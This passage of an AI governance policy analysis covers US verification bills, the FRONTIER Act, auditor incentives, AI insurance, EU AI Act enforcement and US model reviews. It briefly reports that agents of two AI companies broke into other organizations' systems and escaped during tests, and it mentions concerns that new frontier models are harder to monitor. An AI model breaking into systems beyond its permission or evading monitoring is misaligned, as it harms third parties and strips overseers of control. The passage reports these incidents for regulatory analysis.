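Connecticut went further. Its legislature passed similar language in two bills, and the governor signed one, SB 5, on May 29, 2026 (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers for a pilot program, according to Fathom. A company that passes verification can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

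Under an Ohio bill, H.B. 628, courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to Hadfield and Freedman in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Verification would be voluntary, according to the Ohio Legislative Budget Office's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note*. The bill went to a House committee, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* records no committee approval.

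Ohio's reward could give developers less reason to take care. In the earlier model, a company with $20 billion that faced a $100 billion disaster bore a tenth of the harm if victims won half their cases. If a verifier's approval cut their success rate to a quarter, the company would bear only a twentieth. The verifier would then have to improve safety enough to make up for the weaker threat of a lawsuit. Connecticut's version takes less away from victims but gives companies less reason to take part. The developers that most need checking may also stay out of any voluntary scheme.

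### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It would create three classes of company, and each class would also have the duties of the classes above it in the table.

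| Class | Which companies | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire an auditor each year to check whether the company follows its own safety framework |
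| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

An auditor who checks only whether a developer obeys its own framework could repeat the failure of outside certification in the chemical industry. The verifier, by contrast, would have to judge the framework itself, and an official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for that framework.

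The bill's test of "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private company must then weigh, for instance, faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make these choices, so the bill brings back part of the democratic deficit unless the official's regulations are much more specific.

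A verifier would report at least every six months and send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding.

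The government would have much less power over a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency. The bill fines a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report. Over a year, the fines could reach $365 million, a far more serious threat than SB 53's single $1 million. But the bill names no fine for leaving a weakness unrepaired, although it allows regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

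The bill's computing threshold also has the same weakness as California's. Officials could raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it, even though most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below it. Trahan's summary also says the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

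### Who picks and pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its auditor and its verifier and pays both. The bill bans audit fees that depend on the result and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Verifiers would have to convince the government that they are independent of the AI industry. But an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year.

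Verifiers would also be safe from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A practical reason for this protection is that no small testing company could risk a $100 billion claim. But Hadfield and Clark note that American law also shielded the credit-rating agencies from liability before 2008, and that no government agency formally oversaw them. The FRONTIER Act would provide that oversight, so holding verifiers accountable would depend almost entirely on the government's willingness to revoke a license.

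### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement for two years.

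The researchers randomly moved about half of the 473 plants to the new system, where they assigned auditors at random and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Soon afterwards, other engineers did "back-checks", repeating the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

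Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and became more truthful only under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report.

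The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it cannot show which mattered most. The central fee was also higher than plants normally paid, which gave auditors enough money to do the work properly. But the result was convincing enough for Gujarat to adopt random assignment in 2015.

The same economists arranged for Gujarat's regulator to inspect a random group of plants about twice as often as usual. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) found that the extra visits barely reduced pollution. Officials were already using their judgment to visit the worst plants, so most of the additional inspections went to plants with smaller violations. Increasing inspections alone did much less to reduce pollution than giving auditors a reason to report truthfully.

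### What carries over to AI audits

The companies that signed the September accord are choosing their own auditors before the December 31 deadline, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The government could easily change who pays by charging every large developer a fee and paying the auditors itself. The FRONTIER Act already requires developers to pay fees for a government register, though not for the audits.

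The bill also allows something like a back-check, since the Commerce Department official could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. These repeat assessments would have to be common, hard to predict and done by a different verifier to have the effect seen in Gujarat.

Repeating an AI test is harder than repeating a pollution reading. An engineer can take a second reading from the same chimney a week later. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a model could help make a pathogen because one thought of a better way to question it, or because the developer changed the model between tests. Penalizing verifiers for every disagreement would encourage them to copy one another. It would be fairer to keep an exact copy of the model, check whether the first team ran the tests it described, and penalize only errors that a competent team would have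 avoided.

Assigning verifiers to developers at random is even harder. Few organizations can test a frontier model well, and some of them will have worked for the developer recently. Developers would also object to giving their secrets to a company they had not chosen. But a lottery among three qualified verifiers with no recent ties to the developer would remove much of the verifiers' incentive to please it.

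Assigning verifiers by lottery would also undermine the market that Hadfield and Clark want. If developers cannot choose their verifier, a verifier gains nothing by inventing a cheaper or less disruptive test. The government could restore some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up when others repeated their tests. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, which the evidence from Gujarat suggests they will neglect if their customers choose them.

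### When insurance reduces harm

An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, which gives it a reason to be accurate that verifiers lack. But insurance can make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout therefore asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages.

Take the earlier example of a company that can afford to pay for a $10 billion harm. A safeguard costs $0.5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of that harm from 20 to 10 percent, which saves $1 billion a year on average, so an uninsured company buys it. If an insurer agrees to pay $9 billion of any loss and charges the same premium with or without the safeguard, the safeguard saves the company only $0.1 billion a year. The company then stops buying it, so the insurance spreads the cost of the harm but also doubles its likelihood. If the insurer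 instead inspects the company and takes $0.9 billion off the premium when the safeguard is in place, the company buys it again.

The insurer has to observe what the insured company does and adjust the price or terms. Trout lists other tools, including deductibles and safety research. But inspections cost money, and insurers sometimes skip them or charge too little to win customers.

An insurer can also save money without preventing harm. It benefits when victims lose in court, whether or not its customer was careful. After a hacking incident, cyber insurers often send the customer to lawyers who control the investigation and may discourage written reports, because a victim's lawyer could use them. That keeps claims down but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the incident. An insurer also will not worry much about a pathogen if investigators are unlikely to discover which model helped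 make it.

Trout thinks insurers can add the most in very large non-product accidents, where the victims are not the company's customers. Managers are likely to underestimate rare disasters, especially in a young industry with optimistic founders.

But a company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy enough insurance, because coverage beyond the value of its own assets would protect only people outside the company. Trout therefore argues that the law would have to require insurance.

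Trout prefers a narrow insurance requirement that makes a few leading developers buy large amounts of cover for catastrophes. A requirement that applied to many companies, covered routine losses and accepted low limits would mostly create paperwork. He would ban "pure captives", which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself, because a captive brings in no outside money and no independent inspector.

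His preferred insurer is a specialized monopoly, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, as American nuclear utilities own theirs. Hadfield and Clark's plan is nearly the opposite, because it relies on competition to make private regulators inventive. With a single insurer, developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one, and the insurer could keep the savings from any safety research it paid for. In a mutual, each developer would lose money when another had an accident, so it would want the others inspected. But the developers would also own the insurer that inspects them, and they might all prefer low premiums to strict conditions.

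A mutual with a few members would struggle to pay for a $100 billion disaster. After September 11, 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses. A similar arrangement for AI would make cover available, but would move part of the cost to taxpayers and weaken the insurer's reasons to be strict.

### What insurers sell and exclude

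Insurers have mostly responded to AI by covering errors in particular products and excluding broader risks. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors. The exclusion denies coverage for almost any claim connected with a company's use or development of AI.

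Insurers worry more about correlated losses than about the size of any single loss. A broker at Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers usually rely on their customers' accidents being independent, but businesses that use the same model may all have the same accident on the same day.

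Some policies do require evidence of safety. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems after examining how well they work. Armilla, which sells cover through Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before insuring it and can pay if the model's accuracy later falls well below its original level. In February 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its AI agents after they were certified under AIUC-1, the standard that Trout's employer wrote.

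These conditions mostly concern product accidents, such as a customer service agent that invents a refund policy. They give a business a reason to test its agent, but the risk of losing customers already gave it one. No publicly known insurance policy requires a frontier developer to adopt particular safeguards against a model helping with biological weapons or against losing control of a model.

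Frontier developers also have little insurance compared with the harm they might do. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, the arrangement Trout would ban.

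Hadfield and Freedman blame the lack of clear liability rules, because an insurer cannot set a price until it knows when its customer will have to pay. Unclear rules are part of the explanation, and legislators could clarify them. Trout favors making developers liable without proof of fault and concentrating responsibility on them, so that the insurer knows whose conduct to watch. But even with clear rules, an insurer would not know how likely a model is to escape or help make a pathogen. Insurers and verifiers would both need good tests for that.

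Insurers and verifiers could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A verifier that the government assigned and paid could give its findings to the insurer as well as the regulator, giving the insurer an independent view of the risk. A developer with bad results would then pay higher premiums long before anyone declared an emergency. This would add some of the early pressure that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Congress would still have to require the insurance, and officials would still have to judge whether the verifier's tests were any good.

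## The European Union: a code written by appointed experts and standards written by committees

Officials need someone to define a good test before they can judge a verifier's tests. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, leaves most of that detail to specialists. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They had no money at stake but depended on companies for information. A committee is writing technical standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. It has plenty of information, but many of its members work for companies that will have to follow the standards.

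### Which models the Code covers

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and respect copyright. Frontier developers have further duties because their models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. They must test for such risks and reduce them, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these rules.

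According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the European rules but not to most of SB 53. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may add a model below the threshold if it is as capable or as influential as those above it, and can change the threshold without a new law. SB 53 lost that flexibility before it passed.

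### Thirteen unpaid experts

In the summer of 2024 the AI Office advertised for people to lead the drafting of the code. Candidates had to be academics or other independent experts, and the office judged them on their knowledge, their ability to run a large consultation and their independence. They had to declare their interests and could have no financial stake in the outcome, and the role was unpaid.

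The office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal management. The posts were unpaid and took months, and people who can accept those terms usually have a salary from a university or a nonprofit. So the terms kept out commercial interests, but also most of the engineers who were building frontier models.

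The experts got their information from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. They received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). The first two drafts appeared in November and December 2024, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025), so the 13 volunteer experts had only weeks to deal with the 354 submissions on the first. The third draft followed in March 2025, and the final text, due by May 2, came out on July 10.

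Before each new draft, the chairs also held separate workshops with developers, but not with other participants. The AI Office had planned this from the start, on the grounds that the Code was mainly for developers, and promised to share the minutes with everyone else.

### What changed between drafts

The AI Office had wanted the Code to include performance indicators where appropriate. The drafters dropped them from the third draft, told participants not to expect them in the final version, and relied instead on stronger reporting duties. Officials can learn from reports what a company did, but good indicators would also have let them judge whether those measures worked. The American chemical industry's code also lacked a way to judge this.

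The draft also had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final Code has 10, partly because the experts merged several of them.

Politicians were angriest about a change in how the Code treated discrimination. Earlier drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every frontier developer would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. ANSA (2025), an Italian news agency, reported that members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move". Under the final Code, developers are to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

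Companies had pressed for a lighter text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code (Euronews, 2025). In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Campaigners also complained to the EU's ombudsman that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025).

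Most of these accounts come from people who wanted stricter rules, and a draft that changes in a company's favor after lobbying may have changed for other reasons. The chairs, for instance, had to stay within the Act and had promised to simplify the text. The final Code also kept duties that cost developers money, and Meta disliked it enough to refuse to sign. The lobbying probably did soften the Code slightly, since the experts needed developers to explain how their models worked.

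### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A frontier developer that signs it agrees to do the following:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides each risk into levels, based mostly on what a model can do, and sets out which levels it will accept. It gives the AI Office the full text.
2. For each model, it assesses four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others.
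3. It tests the model in a way that brings out its full abilities, and has qualified outsiders test it too.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasoning, normally before release.
6. After release it keeps watching for problems and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

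California and New York left the fourth of these promises out of their laws. The Code includes it, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. An official who thinks a developer has set the level too high can at least read the reasoning and challenge it. This makes the Code closer than SB 53 to Braithwaite's scheme, in which an agency reviews the rules a company writes for itself, although under the Code the developer does not have to wait for approval.

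A developer can skip outside testing only if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified testers and found none. There are few qualified testers, so the second exception could apply often unless the AI Office checks how hard the developer looked.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither is Meta. Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, but it signed the White House accord fourteen months later.

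A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act. It must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and may have to persuade officials that its own method is as good as the Code's. Signing saves that work. The Commission has also said that it will mostly monitor whether signatories keep to the Code, and that signatories can expect "increased trust", according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Other developers can expect more requests for information.

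The Code does not bind courts, and following it does not prove that a company has obeyed the Act. But a signatory that breaks its commitments loses its easiest defense, and the Commission takes those commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Code is therefore less voluntary than the pledges to the White House were.

Companies also had reason to cooperate with the drafting because the Act lets the Commission write common rules itself if a code is late or inadequate. American developers faced no comparable threat when they wrote their accord.

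### The AI Office's powers

Developers had to obey the Act from August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year. In the spring of 2026, European officials worried about what Mythos, Anthropic's new model, could do to computer systems. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting about it with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson could only say that the Commission would get access after August if it needed to. By June, Anthropic had offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

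Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from any developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alarm, the office can test the model or appoint experts to do so, and the developer must give them access, including to source code. If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, highlights a gentler option in which the developer offers a remedy and the Commission makes it legally binding. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

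The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph estimates that the maximum would exceed €9 billion, roughly 10,000 times the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

In the earlier worked model, a company gained $0.3 billion a year by ignoring a mandated safeguard, so only an expected penalty larger than that would deter it. The European fine of three percent of revenue reaches that amount for a company with $10 billion in sales. If the company expects only a one in four chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion, which requires sales of more than $40 billion. The fine is therefore large enough to deter the biggest companies even if officials miss most breaches, but a smaller developer might still ignore the safeguard.

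### The people who do the checking

The chance of catching a developer that breaks the rules depends mostly on staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These figures probably count different groups at different times, but by any of them, a few dozen specialists are responsible for every frontier model sold in Europe. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

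The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on proving that AI-controlled systems are safe, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Most panel members are academics. The EU pays its own specialists a small fraction of the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, so it will struggle to hire people who have recently worked inside a frontier lab.

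### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office says it prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first, and to use its formal powers if those talks fall short (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

It still used those powers quickly. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Frontier developers had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. Because it asked so many companies at once, a request did not imply that the company had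 done something wrong, and officials could compare the answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer examination because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI had reported its break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

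In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents. It exempts models that a developer uses only for research and testing before putting them on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers read the exemption that way, but others say that a developer preparing a model for the European market has to follow the rules throughout the model's development. No court has decided the question.

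By early December 2026, after four months of enforcement, the Commission had announced no fine and no order to withdraw a model. That is a reasonable record for so short a time. When the EU began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases in the first year and fined nobody, yet Christoph thinks companies took the law more seriously once officials began asking questions. The greater worry is that officials may be unable to check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organizations and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

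### How the standards committee works

Most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses depend on harmonized standards, which the EU requests from private standards bodies. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Act works like a product safety law in this respect. Legislators require a hiring system to be accurate and to allow human oversight. A standard then explains how to measure accuracy and what the person overseeing the system needs to see.

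Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Each sends experts, who draft the text in working groups and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then comment and vote, and larger countries have more votes.

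Neither CEN nor CENELEC pays these experts. Their employers usually pay for their time, and some national bodies charge for taking part. A large company can easily send someone to years of meetings, but a charity or a small business often cannot. The EU therefore funds a few organizations to speak for consumers, workers and small companies, but these organizations have no vote on the final text. In early 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory looked up 143 members of the committee and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. Fewer than one in ten came from civil society.

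Once the committee has finished a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and can publish a reference to it in the EU's official journal. Once the reference is published, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume that it obeys the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The EU has used this system for products such as toys and machinery since the 1980s. It gives companies certainty before they sell anything, and authorities in 27 countries apply the same test.

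The Code of Practice gives no such presumption, so a standard written by a private committee has more legal force than a code written by experts whom public officials appointed. The Act also treats the Code as temporary. A harmonized standard for general-purpose models, written by the same kind of committee, could eventually replace it.

### Late standards and a late law

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which included giving the most delayed drafts to small groups and letting a standard skip its final vote if it had done well in an earlier one. Even with these measures, they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026.

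The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, before the standards explaining how to follow them were ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The final version took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
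| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The main reason the Commission gave for the delay was that standards were missing. It proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. It also mentioned that some countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

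Businesses had wanted a delay for their own reasons. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused. Four months later it proposed a delay almost as long for some rules. The standards had slipped further by then, but the Commission had also made cutting regulation a priority, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules. So the missing standards were a real problem, but they were also a convenient reason to do what many companies and some governments already wanted.

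Under the original proposal, the rules would have started only when the standards were ready, so a company that disliked the rules could have gained time by having its employees prolong the committee's debate. There is no good evidence that anyone did this, and companies that had already prepared for the rules wanted the standards quickly. The final law removed this incentive by fixing the dates on which the rules start. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate, but it would then need the technical knowledge it had relied on the committee to provide.

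The duties for general-purpose models kept their original date. The Code was about ten weeks late, and it was ready before those duties began.

### Knowledge and incentives in the two systems

| | Code of Practice | Harmonized standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the writers | The AI Office | National standards bodies |
| Who paid them | Nobody, beyond their usual employers | Mostly companies and other employers |
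| Original deadline | May 2025 | April 2025 |
| Completion | July 2025 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Benefit of following the text | A recognized way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity |

The Code's speed seems to support appointing experts, though the experts also had an easier job than the committee. The thirteen experts could settle arguments themselves, while the committee had to find wording that dozens of national delegations would accept. But the experts were also writing for a few large companies and could leave each one to fill in the details. The committee has to write tests that suit a bank, a hospital and an elevator maker, and that an inspector can apply to all of them.

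Leaving the details to developers also let the experts work around gaps in their own knowledge. They could not inspect unreleased models or a lab's records, so they could hardly have set the exact test score at which a model becomes too dangerous. Instead, they specified how a developer should make that decision and required it to explain its reasoning. This approach is sensible given how little the experts knew, but it leaves the developer's incentives largely unchanged.

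The AI Office now has the power to obtain information that the experts could only ask for. If it compares the answers from 30 companies, it can learn which methods work and write them into the next version of the Code. The third draft noted, however, that signatories would have to sign any update. A developer that dislikes a stricter version could decline to sign it and try to show compliance another way, so the office would have to be ready to reject weak alternatives.

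The standards committee has more practical knowledge than the appointed experts but less independence. An engineer who has built a hiring system knows which records it keeps and which tests would take a year, in more detail than an outsider could learn through consultation. The engineer also knows which requirement would be cheapest for their employer, and may favor it. This does little harm on many subjects, such as a common format for keeping records, where most companies benefit from having a standard. It matters more when a strict standard would protect job applicants, who pay the companies nothing and are barely represented on the committee. The Commission could reduce the problem by paying for independent experts' time and giving consumer and labor groups a vote.

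### Questions that experts cannot settle

Some of the committee's decisions are not technical. Suppose 200 people from each of two regions apply for a job, and 100 from the first region are qualified but only 50 from the second. A hiring system selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones for interviews, regardless of region. It therefore selects 90 people from the first region and 55 from the second.

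The system is fair by one common measure, because a qualified person has the same chance in either region. It is unfair by another, because people from the second region get far fewer interviews, perhaps as a result of worse schools. An engineer can calculate both measures but has no special authority to say which one should count. If the committee writes one measure into the standard, it settles a political argument, whereas if it requires each company to choose and document a measure, it leaves that argument to employers.

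Hadfield and Clark call this general problem a "democratic deficit," and European courts have dealt with a version of it. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonized standards form part of EU law. Standards bodies kept charging people to read them, which made it harder for citizens to object to the rules. In 2024 the court ruled that the public interest required free access to the toy safety standards in that case.

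Supporters of the system reply that elected legislators chose the aims, and that the Commission can refuse to recognize a standard that falls short of them. This reply has some merit, but the Commission has few people who can check a long technical document for a hidden choice about fairness, and refusing a standard that is already more than a year late would cause further delay.

The same objection applies to the Code in a different form, because the experts decided which risks every frontier developer must assess. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen, or to treat ethnic groups differently across a million decisions. But whether both dangers belong on the compulsory list also depends on how much people care about each. Parliament could have written the list into the Act and left the experts to work out the tests.

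## Government experts without fixed rules: model reviews in the United States in 2026

In June 2026, American officials held back the best models of two companies without any published test for deciding which models were too dangerous to release. The European Union, by contrast, published its code for frontier developers more than a year before officials could enforce the rules behind it.

### The alarm over Mythos

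Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected organizations, which could use it to repair their own systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software, according to Tom's Hardware.

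*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a call between Vice President JD Vance and the heads of the largest AI companies. Vance feared that local governments were not equipped to handle cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House had spent more than a year removing rules on AI, but by May was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the strongest models.

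Officials had other motives too. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House wanted to avoid the political fallout from an AI-enabled attack and was considering whether such models could give the Pentagon and intelligence agencies new ways to attack others. Early government access suited both officials who wanted to delay a release because they feared blame and those who wanted to see the model first because they wanted its capabilities.

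Government specialists could confirm what Mythos did once they had it, but officials first became worried because Anthropic warned them. A less candid developer might have said nothing, and no federal law would have required it to warn them.

### The order of June 2

In May, the White House tried to set up a procedure through an executive order, drafted to let developers volunteer their strongest models for government testing up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. David Sacks had telephoned President Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary system could become compulsory licensing in practice.

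Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that opponents of regulation had made a mistake. They expected officials to seek access to dangerous models anyway, and to get it through private conversations on terms that changed from case to case. When a serious threat appeared, they expected a White House under pressure to improvise and probably overreach. They published this on May 26, less than three weeks before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

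Trump signed a milder order on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes from the May draft. Agencies would have to consult the Commerce Secretary, and the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14.

The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary process with the developers:

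1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

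The order states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or approval before release. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government over how it carries out the process. The order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming, so a developer could cooperate for the full 30 days and still not know whether the government would object to a release.

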